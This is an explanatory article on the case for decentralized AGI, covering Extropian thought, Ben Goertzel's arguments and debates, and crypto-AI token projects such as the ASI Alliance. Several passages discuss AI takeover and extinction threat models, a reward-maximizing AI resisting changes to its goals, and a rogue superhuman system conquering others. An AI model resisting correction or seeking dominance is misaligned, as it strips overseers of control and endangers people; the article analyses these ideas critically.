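# Arguments for decentralized AGI in crypto-AI, effective accelerationism and defensive accelerationism since 2022

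## What decentralized AGI means, and the argument before 2022

Decentralized AGI is artificial general intelligence that no single company, government or group of experts controls. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people; superintelligence is AI far beyond that. Advocates of decentralization usually argue that whoever controlled such a system alone would hold power over everyone else, and that a small group working in private would make mistakes that outsiders could have caught. Opponents reply that a technology this powerful is too dangerous to hand to everyone. Transhumanists, who think that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, worked out much of the argument for decentralization on mailing lists and at small conferences in the 1990s and 2000s. Since 2022, cryptocurrency developers, technology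 investors and critics of AI regulation have made their own versions of it.

### Basic terms

Most of these arguments are aimed at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. A lab that keeps the weights on its own servers can set the price, turn customers away, and change or withdraw the model. A model has open weights if the lab publishes them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run or alter the model. Once other people have copies, the lab has no practical way to recall them.

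Crypto-AI projects use blockchains and tokens to pay for, own or govern AI systems. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep together under common rules. Its designers want no single party to control it. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that enforce their own terms. In an article on an early crypto-AI project, The Innovator (2017) explained that two AI agents can use them to exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other automatically. The agents pay in tokens, which are tradable units whose ownership the blockchain records. A token may serve as money, a claim on earnings or a vote. Stake is the tokens that a holder locks in a network in return for weight in its decisions and a share of its rewards. That weight usually depends on the number of tokens staked, so one rich holder can outvote many small ones.

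### Four senses of "decentralized"

People who call an AI system decentralized may mean any of four things:

- Spread hardware: computers belonging to many separate parties train or run the system.
- Spread ownership: many people hold a claim on its assets or earnings.
- Spread decision rights: no small group can settle what the system does, who may change it or what its developers build next.
- Open access: anyone can use, inspect or alter it without asking permission.

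Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, drew a related distinction among three axes of decentralization in a 2017 essay, *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, carried by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). The "architectural" axis covers how many physical computers a system has and how many can fail at once. The "political" axis is the number of people or organizations that control those computers, and the "logical" axis is whether the system's interface and data look like one object or many. Buterin thought the three were largely independent. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a reply from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reserves "decentralization" for the spread of power, since engineers already have terms such as "fault tolerant" for the spread of machines. That is reasonable for AGI, because the fear is about power. But ownership,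 votes and access give people power in different ways, and a project can widen one while restricting another.

Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, was more decentralized in some respects than in others. Meta trained it on its own computers and then published the weights. Access was fairly open because anyone with the hardware could run it, although the license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Ownership was also spread out in a sense, because Meta's shares trade on the stock market. Decision rights remained concentrated, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and nobody outside Meta had a say in what the company trained or whether it would publish the next model.

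### Spontaneous order

The Extropians, a libertarian-leaning transhumanist movement of the 1990s, brought a general distrust of central planning to the subject. In *Order Without Orderers* (1991), their leading figure, the philosopher Max More, distinguished constructed orders, such as a car or a company's legal structure, from spontaneous ones, such as a language or a market, which arise when many people follow common rules without anyone designing the result.

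More's case for markets rests on an argument about knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made decades earlier. To run an economy, a planner would have to know what billions of people want and what they know how to do. Much of that know-how is tacit: a producer may deal well with customers but be unable to explain how. Officials also publish statistics late and then revise them. He thought planners would fail "no matter how powerful their data processing capacities". Prices pass on the relevant information without anyone having to see the whole economy. He applied the same reasoning to software, describing "agoric" systems in which programs bid against one another for memory and disk space. But he did not want spontaneous order everywhere, since writing a paper takes planning and a free society would contain many smaller planned organizations.

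Five years later, More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, looked forward to "a polycentric system of distributed power" and rejected central control by "self-proclaimed experts". More's *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society" and accepted hierarchical institutions so long as people were free to leave them.

These arguments concern societies and economies, and do not settle who should build or own an AGI. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who later did most to join the two subjects, was on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 and did not accept the premise. Goertzel (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, objected that a social system can settle into many stable states, some of them lasting and bad, and that people have to steer collectively toward the better ones. More replied the same day, in *Re: The Extropian Principles (Spontaneous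 Order)* (1996), that markets may not find the best result but find better ones than any other known system, and asked what Goertzel proposed instead. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, called the movement "libertarian transhumanism" and complained that it paid little attention to the people technology would leave behind.

### The case for building AGI in the open

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied the worry about power directly to AI at the first AGI conference in 2008. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that the builders of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity whether they like it or not, and that the stakes will tempt them to serve themselves. He argued that transparency, the usual remedy for agents who might betray the people they represent, requires making the AI's design public, which also lets as many people as possible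 look for errors.

Governments keep the details of nuclear weapons secret, arguably to everyone's benefit, but Hibbard thought this a poor argument for keeping AI designs secret. He argued that an elite that uses nuclear weapons destroys wealth and loses its legitimacy, so it has reason to hold back, whereas an elite that uses AI selfishly grows stronger and can use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. He conceded that malicious people could exploit an open design, but answered that well-meaning builders must stay ahead of them, and that progress would be slow enough for democratic governments, with their far greater resources, to respond and win the race. Unlike More, who relied on the market, Hibbard wanted a strong state to back open access.

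Goertzel took on the main opposing view two years later. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was its central thinker. Goertzel had been its director of research, and it had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who pursues advanced AGI without a provably safe design is very likely to end the human race. He could find no careful argument for it in print, so he put one together from four premises he had heard:

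1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Past a certain level an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, in a "hard takeoff" that people could hardly stop.
4. Such a takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless the original design was provably friendly.

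Goertzel found the first plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He saw no way yet to estimate the probability of what would follow. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because the proof would depend on today's physics and on a mathematical definition of friendliness that nobody has.

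He wanted researchers to experiment instead, by building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers and studying their ethics along with their thinking. Humanity would then choose whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the species. He granted that AGI could wipe people out, but said he worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early versions. His plan, like Hibbard's answer about malicious users, depends heavily on AI advancing gradually. If a takeoff could begin from one of the early systems, there would be no safe period in which to experiment.

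The post is more clearly an argument against delay than one for decentralization. It mentions openness only in passing, in the wish to proceed "carefully and openly", and an AGI Nanny would be a highly centralized power. Goertzel and Joel Pitt made the explicit case for decentralization in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They said they were strongly skeptical of "self-appointed elite groups", even saintly ones. They argued that secrecy would not keep AGI out of bad hands, because outsiders can seize a closed project by force, its leadership can be subverted and its members can defect. They also argued that open projects such as the operating system Linux get more criticism, and so more repairs. They expected some countries to ignore government bans, which would leave the work to less scrupulous developers.

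They called their preference for openness intuitive and admitted that it was no panacea, since terrorists could copy an open project and use it for their own purposes. They argued that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because they seldom have the engineering skill, but they could not say how far that protection extends. A general AI would weaken it by supplying the missing skill.

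### OpenAI's promise and SingularityNET's tokens

OpenAI brought a similar ideal to a much larger audience. It launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel. In the founding post as it now stands, OpenAI (2015) describes AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It also promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish.

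Early copies of that promise differ by one word. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the post on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, with the ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending a day later. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also from launch day, omits "safely", so it is unclear when OpenAI changed the text. With that word, OpenAI promised to distribute AI only as far as safety allowed, but did not say who would judge that.

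OpenAI also changed what it promised to share. In its founding post it had written of spreading AI itself, but on an early mission page, from when it had a staff of 60, it promised to spread "AGI's benefits". A company can share benefits through cheap products or payments while keeping the model and every decision about it to itself. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, sold access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 without releasing the weights, and in March 2023 declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

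In 2017, Goertzel founded SingularityNET with the robot designer David Hanson and others. Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* described their planned Ethereum marketplace, where anyone could offer an AI service and AI agents could subcontract work to one another through smart contracts. Goertzel hoped that AGI would emerge from the combination of many people's programs, so he saw decentralization as a technical path to AGI as well as a political safeguard. He told the magazine that his deepest motives and Hanson's were "transhumanist ones".

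The money came from a sale of tokens called AGI. According to FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017), buyers had asked for $361 million worth, and the company capped individual purchases. *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* quotes a note on Goertzel's own site, in which he was pleased to have "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The sale distributed tokens to many buyers, but that did not by itself give them any say over the research.

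### What changed in 2022 and 2023

AGI had been moving out of the fringe for some years. In *Ben Goertzel*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goertzel recalled organizing the first AGI workshop in 2006, for about 60 people, and marveled that the term had since entered corporate marketing and national politics. OpenAI then released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, giving the general public access to a capable general-purpose model controlled by a single company.

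Earlier that month FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had gone bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard AI as a threat to human survival. FTX's charitable fund had paid for AI safety research, and FTX itself had bought a large stake in Anthropic. Opponents of AI safety advocates could now point to the scandal, and blockchain enthusiasts had a new example of what can happen when customers trust one company with their money. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and control over AI became a practical political issue.

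Four positions against concentrated control have been prominent since then, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is. AGI builders want many independent developers to create AGI in the open. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel calls this the best way to avoid catastrophe. Crypto-AI projects want the users and suppliers of AI to own and govern it through tokens. Effective accelerationists, whose movement began on Twitter in 2022, want competing companies to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Defensive accelerationism, which Buterin proposed in 2023, would speed up technologies that favor defense and spread power ahead of those that favor attack or control. Its supporters want this because they fear both concentrated power and an AI catastrophe.

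## The AGI builders' case, as Ben Goertzel makes it

Goertzel has kept making the case for decentralized AGI since ChatGPT appeared, and he is still trying to build an AGI himself. At SingularityNET his team is writing Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that evolve by simulated natural selection. His essays and interviews since 2022 add up to an argument with six premises:

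1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years, and superintelligence soon afterwards.
2. An AGI's character will depend on how people design it, who controls it and what work it does while it is learning.
3. Large companies will aim it at profit, and governments at military power.
4. An AGI with such narrow goals would be dangerous, most of all in the period before it becomes superintelligent.
5. An AGI that a great many people help to build and govern is less likely to have narrow goals.
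6. AGI ought to benefit all people and other sentient beings, whoever happens to build it first.

He concludes that AGI should grow "more like Linux or the Internet" than like a company's product. The phrase comes from the show notes to London Futurists' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI, with Ben Goertzel* (2023), which give Windows and the mobile phone ecosystem as examples to avoid.

The claim about whom AGI ought to benefit is the only moral premise. The others are empirical, and the evidence for them varies a good deal. A reader could accept every forecast on the list and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they believe an elected government has the right to decide what AGI is for.

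### How near AGI is, and who is ahead

In Digital Disruption's interview *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel predicted human-level AGI in 2029, plus or minus two or three years. He took the date from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast it in 2005 by extending trends in computing power. In 2026 Goertzel debated Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who expects superintelligence to go badly. In Shapira's transcript, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel predicted that AGI would become significantly superhuman within six months to a year of reaching human level, mainly by rewriting its own software.

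Goertzel does not think that large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will lead to AGI on their own. Companies train them with backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts the whole network together, and then freeze the weights, so the finished model cannot keep learning as a brain does. Goertzel favors predictive coding, which can update each artificial neuron separately. He told Digital Disruption that no big technology company was trying to scale it up, although leading journals had published work on it, because a company that earns money from one method has a strong incentive to keep refining it. This is his best evidence that commercial motives already narrow AI research, but it is weaker evidence about what goals a company's AGI would have.

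The premise that AGI is near has become easier to defend. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published in response by the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, said that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, but it did report striking results. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between requests. OpenAI had also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it.

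That proof is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's remark to Shapira that language models recombine their training material "in a shallow way", though he would credit some of the success to the other software companies now attach to the models. The results also count against his expectation that an outside project will build AGI first. The most capable systems belong to the companies he distrusts and rely mainly on neural networks.

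### Linux and the internet as models

Calum Chace, a co-host of the London Futurists podcast, wrote up the interview in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*. He writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, trusts large companies or individual governments to host a superintelligence, while Goertzel wants open-source movements to control it democratically.

Linux, Goertzel's model, partly fits that wish. Thousands of programmers write it, anyone may copy and alter it, and no owner can withdraw it. But Linus Torvalds, who began the project in 1991, still has the last word on what enters the main version. Large companies can also control products built on Linux. Google directs the development of Android, the most widely used phone system, which runs on Linux and is part of the phone ecosystem that Goertzel cites as a warning.

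The internet is an even more awkward example, as Goertzel has admitted. In Digital Money Box's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*, he says that the internet was decentralized when he began writing decentralized AI code in the 1990s, and that he did not foresee how centralized it would become. Google, Facebook and Tencent later built what he calls huge centralized mirrors of it in their data centers. They did this without owning the internet or changing its open rules, because a service with more users and more machines was usually cheaper to run and more useful. An open AGI would face the same pressure, because large models need a lot of hardware. Goertzel told Shapira that he plans to attract volunteer developers, as Linux did, and to write software that can use the processors in people's phones and laptops.

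### Why he does not expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. On their account, developers train these systems but cannot choose or inspect the goals that result, and a superintelligence with almost any goal would take the resources people need to live. If they are right, it makes little difference who owns the system.

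Goertzel replied that autumn in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He granted that nobody can rule out extinction but denied that this makes it likely. As in his 2010 post, he dismissed the point that a mind drawn at random would not care about people, because nobody will draw one at random. He argued that developers will start from human culture and give their systems human purposes, a process he compared to raising a child.

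That answers an old Yudkowsky argument better than it answers the book, which is about training methods that developers use and do not fully control. Goertzel also accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the book's claim covers only AI built with something like today's technology. Goertzel intends Hyperon to work quite differently, so he could accept much of the book's case against the labs and still defend his own project.

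His deeper objection is about what intelligence is. A well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scores an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. A system that maximizes a fixed reward score has no reason to spare anything the score leaves out, and it has a reason to stop people from changing the score. Goertzel told Chace that Yudkowsky assumes a superintelligence of this kind, and that he understands Yudkowsky's conclusion given that assumption.

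Goertzel rejects the assumption in favor of "open-ended intelligence", an idea from the researchers David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas. He had already discussed it in his 2015 article *Superintelligence*, alongside the warnings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An open-ended intelligence has no single score to maximize. It balances individuation, the drive to preserve itself and its boundaries, against self-transcendence, the drive to grow into something its earlier self could not have understood. Its goals change with its surroundings, as he thinks human goals do. According to Chace, he considers rigid goal-seeking more dangerous and less likely to produce a superintelligence.

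The distinction is less reassuring than he suggests. A system that wants to survive and grow will need energy and materials, so it can come into conflict with people even if it isn't maximizing anything. If its goals are fluid, an early fondness for people may not last. Goertzel also told Chace that a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to humans, which is all Yudkowsky's argument requires.

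Goertzel also argues that intelligence tends to bring kindness. Yudkowsky and Bostrom hold the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. Goertzel accepts this in theory but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more compassion, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals. He adds that developers can already shape the values of language models through training. The comparison between species is suggestive, but mammals' compassion could instead come from nursing their young. Language models arguably support the orthogonality thesis, since developers can train equally capable models to behave well or badly.

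Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, took up the problem of fluid goals directly. He represents an AGI as a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and a round of self-modification as a function F that turns one distribution into the next. Suppose that F always brings any two distributions x and y closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

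d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y), with c < 1

The contraction mapping theorem then guarantees that repeated self-modification converges on a single distribution that further self-modification doesn't change. Goertzel proposes giving the AGI a "metagoal", a goal about how it manages its other goals, that pushes its self-modification toward this pattern. In another version, the goals may keep changing, but only slowly. He only sketches the proofs. Even a complete proof of convergence would show only that the AGI's goals become stable, and those stable goals could include conquest.

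### How many superhuman AIs would live together

Shapira asked Goertzel for his "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Goertzel replied that nobody has a rational way to estimate it, and joked that if he had to pick a number, he would say "π percent" because pi is a nice number. He also said that a figure below 0.01% would be optimistic about geopolitics, since governments already have weapons that might wipe out humanity and scientists will invent worse ones even without AGI.

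Shapira then asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of every AI developer's research. Goertzel said he would, because it would speed up groups like his own as well as large companies and the Chinese government, and he expected to reach AGI before them anyway. His answer depends heavily on that expectation. If a large company is ahead, turning the dial leaves less time to prevent the outcome he fears. He had sounded more cautious in SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel*, insisting that developers should not rush if they want an ethical AGI.

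Shapira's strongest objection was that he could not see how a stable balance would emerge among many independent parties with superhuman AI. He argued that as AI systems get better at achieving goals, they will get in one another's way, because they share one world and one side's success can be another's defeat. He also thought it likely that at least one system would go rogue and try to conquer the rest.

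Goertzel answered differently for two periods. Once superintelligence exists, he expects the separate systems to form a "mindplex", more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. The systems could exchange parts of their minds directly, and he argued that agents who share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things. He called the picture of rivals on a game board "childish", and said that he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this hardly sums up his achievements in life. He also doubted that a superintelligence would care about accumulating resources.

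The argument from efficiency explains why the AIs would cooperate with one another, but not why they would include people, who would have little to contribute. The playground example has a similar gap, because Goertzel loves his daughter, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would feel anything similar toward humans.

Goertzel is more worried about the earlier period, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people can still direct these systems and will use them against each other. He said that either groups in every country will each have their own AGI, or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will each control a large one. He thought a benevolent, democratic world government would be pleasant but saw no prospect of it within a few years. This argument is stronger than the one about the mindplex because it requires only that AGI be less dangerous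 under the control of many groups than under three leaders. It would still fail if one malicious group with an AGI could do irreparable harm before the others stopped it.

In the debate, Goertzel conceded that acceleration is not an unqualified good and that "There can be bad decentralized things." He allowed that an extremely intelligent AI with repugnant values is probably possible, and that a mindplex could be malevolent. He had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become compassionate. He believed he had found ways to keep a benevolent superintelligence's goals stable, because it could simulate the effects of a change to itself before making it. An AGI of roughly human ability could not do this well, and he had no mathematical proof that its goals would hold during this stage, which he considers the most dangerous.

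He proposes to fill the gap by experiment. His team has built OmegaClaw, an agent that joins a language model to a long-term symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while a user talks to it. Some of its rewrites have disabled it, and at times it has badly misread what a user wanted. The team now has it test each change on a clone first. At the time of the debate, they had not yet added the goal system meant to make it compassionate, so his remedy was still untested.

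### Why lab leaders ask for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the leading labs to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel replied two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He found much of what Amodei and his supporters said reasonable, including their complaint that developers are not being careful enough. But he also saw "sincere worry" mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism, and he tried to explain how the same person can have all of these motives.

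Goertzel begins with evolution, following the biologist E. O. Wilson. Individual selection favors genes that help their carrier have more offspring than its neighbors, which mostly rewards looking after oneself, while group selection rewards sacrifice because it favors genes that help a whole tribe survive. Humans inherited both sets of motives and never reconciled them. Many evolutionary biologists think Wilson gave group selection too much weight, but the essay's argument depends only on the observation that people are both selfish and public-spirited.

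Goertzel then borrows from Freud. In a small band, what was good for one member was roughly good for the group, but in a society of millions the two often diverge, and people learn to hide the conflict from others and from themselves. They tell themselves a story in which they manage the competing demands much better than they do. A person's stated reasons for an action may then be sincere and still leave out much of what caused it. The head of an AI lab can therefore honestly fear AI and also conclude, without noticing how convenient this is, that safety requires whatever suits his company.

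Goertzel treats evil as something that happens to people, companies and nations when individuation or self-transcendence gets out of balance, usually because they are struggling with others over limited resources. Too much individuation hardens a system's boundaries, and too much self-transcendence turns into grandiosity. He writes that grandiosity and self-protection have overtaken him too, more than once. In his account, looking for the right people to control AGI is a mistake. Even if Amodei did not believe his own warning and issued it to hold back competitors, exposing him and putting more honest people in charge would not solve the problem, because they would face the same pressures.

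The essay's title does not fit this theory very well, since "precalculatedly abortive" implies that someone planned for the slowdown to fail. The theory could also apply to nearly anyone who has both a cause and a career, including Goertzel. And explaining why Amodei wants a slowdown does not settle whether a slowdown would be wise.

### From "no one owns it" to "it will be benevolent"

Goertzel makes his most direct claim about safety in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, where he writes that democratic, transparent and decentralized development is "technically safer", much as open-source software is often safer than closed software. He also argues that an AGI is far less likely to end up with narrow and destructive goals when thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it.

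The comparison with software works only in part. Outsiders find faults in open-source programs because they can read the code. A neural network's published weights reveal much less, since researchers can so far interpret only some of what the weights do. Hyperon's symbolic memory may be easier to inspect. But even after someone finds and repairs a fault, anyone with a copy of the old version can keep running it.

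A system with many contributors does not necessarily have broad goals. Nobody owns Bitcoin, yet its miners, the people who run the network's computers, all compete for one narrow reward. An open technology can also serve the ends that Goertzel wants to avoid. Banks and armed forces run Linux, for example.

Goertzel's own writing also gives reasons to doubt his case. In the metagoals paper, he considers having several AI systems monitor each other but rejects the idea because having many parties does not guarantee good behavior unless they have suitable motives. If struggles over scarce resources bring out the worst in everyone, as he argued against Amodei, then a network of competing developers will have the same problem.

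Goertzel says that nothing, including decentralization, can guarantee a good outcome. He can defend the narrower claim that decentralization helps guard against domination. If many parties hold AGI, one company's or ruler's bad aims are less likely to be imposed on everyone, and people who dislike one version can build another. In his account, an AGI becomes kind because its designers put compassion among its top goals and then bring it up well, which either a single company or an open project could do. But an open project could not make everyone who copied the system keep those goals.

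### His own stake

Goertzel has a financial interest in the argument. SingularityNET raised its first money by selling tokens, and its token has since merged with others in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Shapira put the market value of the merged token at $541 million on the day of the debate and asked how its price supported the research. Goertzel explained that SingularityNET had kept back tokens from the original sale and could use them to pay developers. He also described a future business in which customers pay for AI subscriptions in dollars and the system converts the money into tokens, which would create demand for them.

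Shapira did not ask whether this might bias Goertzel, and Goertzel did not bring it up. He was arguing for open AGI years before he had a token to sell, so the money cannot explain where his view came from. But it could make him more willing to believe that the answer is a blockchain network like the one he runs. He was candid that the tokens had got ahead of the research, answering "Hype goes faster than technology" when Shapira pointed out that the projects had already gone from a token called AGI to one called ASI, for artificial superintelligence.

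## The crypto-AI case for AGI owned through tokens

Goertzel's plan leaves open who would pay for it. Thousands of people may be willing to help build an open AGI, but the computers are expensive and programmers need salaries. Linux is funded largely by companies that depend on it and pay their staff to improve it. Crypto-AI projects propose using tokens instead. People who supply computing power, data or models would earn them, users would spend them, and holders would vote on how the network develops, so no company would need to own the result.

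These projects also criticize the big companies in more economic terms than Goertzel usually does. Ocean Protocol, a data-trading project, wrote in its technical white paper that power over data and AI, "and therefore society", is "in the hands of few". It proposed "equalizing the opportunity to access and monetize data". Its co-founder Trent McConaghy, who used to write AI software for chip designers, started from a finding by Google researchers that more data often improves an AI system more than a better algorithm does. If that is right, the companies with the most data will stay ahead, and outsiders can catch up only by pooling theirs.

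### One payment, step by step

McConaghy explained Ocean's design on The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*, using his own DNA as the example. Suppose that a cancer researcher wants to train a model on genetic records that a hospital holds:

1. The hospital lists the records on the network and issues "datatokens", each of which gives access to them.
2. The researcher buys a datatoken, paying in Ocean's general token, OCEAN, and presents it to the hospital's server.
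3. The server confirms the purchase on the blockchain and runs the researcher's training program. The records stay in the hospital, and the researcher takes away only the trained model.
4. The hospital keeps the OCEAN, less any fee to the marketplace where the two met. Some marketplace revenue goes to OceanDAO, which pays for software and publicity. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that is supposed to manage shared funds through smart contracts and its members' votes.
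5. Other people who hold OCEAN get no direct share of the sale. They gain if purchases like this one make the token more valuable.

The last and weakest step connects use of the network to ownership of the token. In another version of the white paper, Ocean Protocol wrote that it designed the token so that its "health rises with usage volume". But if the researcher buys OCEAN just before paying and the hospital sells it for dollars just afterwards, the trades' effects on the price roughly cancel out. Holders benefit mainly when people have a reason to keep the token.

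The payment also doesn't determine who owns the AI. The researcher takes the model, and if a drug company employs the researcher, the company will probably own it. Ocean's system could usefully keep one firm from controlling the supply of data, but an AGI that many people own would need further rules about the finished model.

McConaghy's best argument for tokens is Bitcoin. One person or a small team wrote the original program, and its rewards then led strangers all over the world to run what he called the most powerful computer in the world. He thinks well-designed rewards could do the same for training AI and let decentralized networks overtake the big companies. The comparison is imperfect, because any computer can check a Bitcoin miner's work almost instantly, while it is much harder to check whether a set of medical records is accurate or whether a model gives good advice. A network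 without such checks will end up paying for bad data and bad models. Bittensor and other networks have tried to solve this by having some participants score the work of others.

### Three tokens become one

In March 2024, Ocean, SingularityNET and Fetch.ai agreed to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Humayun Sheikh, an early investor in DeepMind, had founded Fetch.ai to build a network of software agents that find one another and do jobs for users. Goertzel thought its aims were quite similar to SingularityNET's. The three projects planned to combine their tokens (FET from Fetch.ai, OCEAN, and AGIX, the successor to SingularityNET's original AGI token) into a new one called ASI. Holders of FET and AGIX voted for the merger.

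The projects merged little besides their tokens. Mayer Brown's *Is Three a Crowd* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the deal, explains that each project kept its leaders, staff and treasury, and none had a fixed obligation to work with the others. The plan put a four-man council over the Alliance's foundation, with Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and McConaghy and his co-founder Bruce Pon as members.

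Goertzel and McConaghy gave Rutt several reasons for merging their tokens. They had talked for years about working together but had been too busy with their own projects, and a common token would give them a reason to make time. Merging only the tokens would also avoid the fights over management that come with a corporate merger. McConaghy also wanted scale, and he pictured the Alliance as a company that covers every layer of AI, from applications down to computing power, with a separate business unit for each. He expected a larger token to be easier to trade, more visible to buyers and a candidate for exchange-traded funds. Rutt, who disclosed that he had long held AGIX and OCEAN, put the combined value at about $4.2 billion.

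The swap began on July 1, 2024, with AGIX and OCEAN converting into FET, which was to be renamed ASI later. It depended on companies outside the Alliance. Coinbase, one of the largest exchanges, declined to handle the swap for its customers, according to The Block's *Coinbase decides not to support ASI token migration amid AI protocol merger*. Goertzel told Rutt that changing the name in the code was easy and that the delay came from coordinating with the exchanges.

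He also admitted that hardly anyone used blockchains for anything but finance, and that a decentralized service was still slower and harder to use than one on Amazon's servers. Ocean's busiest product paid people to predict whether cryptocurrencies would rise or fall over the next few minutes. SingularityNET and Fetch had expected developers to run AI programs on their own machines, but found that most would rather pay someone else to do it, so both projects were buying servers. Goertzel acknowledged that these were centralized, but pointed out that anyone else could set up a server farm without asking permission.

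Goertzel planned to build an AI so much better than those of the big companies that people would use it regardless of what it ran on. His plan relied on the AI to attract users to the token network, whereas McConaghy hoped the token would help produce the AI. Goertzel presented the two approaches as complementary bets, and said that nobody had yet made token rewards work on a significant scale outside finance.

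### Ocean leaves

On October 9, 2025, Ocean's foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance, effective immediately. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* attributed the move to the foundation's wish to control its own token's economics.

Bùi (2025) reported in *Ocean Protocol Exits ASI Alliance* that some of Ocean's community had resisted the common token, and that holders had never converted about 270 million OCEAN, 19% of the supply.

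The dispute that followed was over a much larger block of tokens. In 2023 Ocean had created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, "for community incentives" and put them in a multisig, a wallet whose spending several keyholders must approve. In their joint plan of April 2024, the three projects confirmed that about 700 million OCEAN would still go to rewards after the merger. In late June 2025, OceanDAO's assets moved to a new Cayman Islands company, Ocean Expeditions, with Pon as its sole director. On July 1 the company converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET. This pool supplied more than half of all the OCEAN ever converted to FET.

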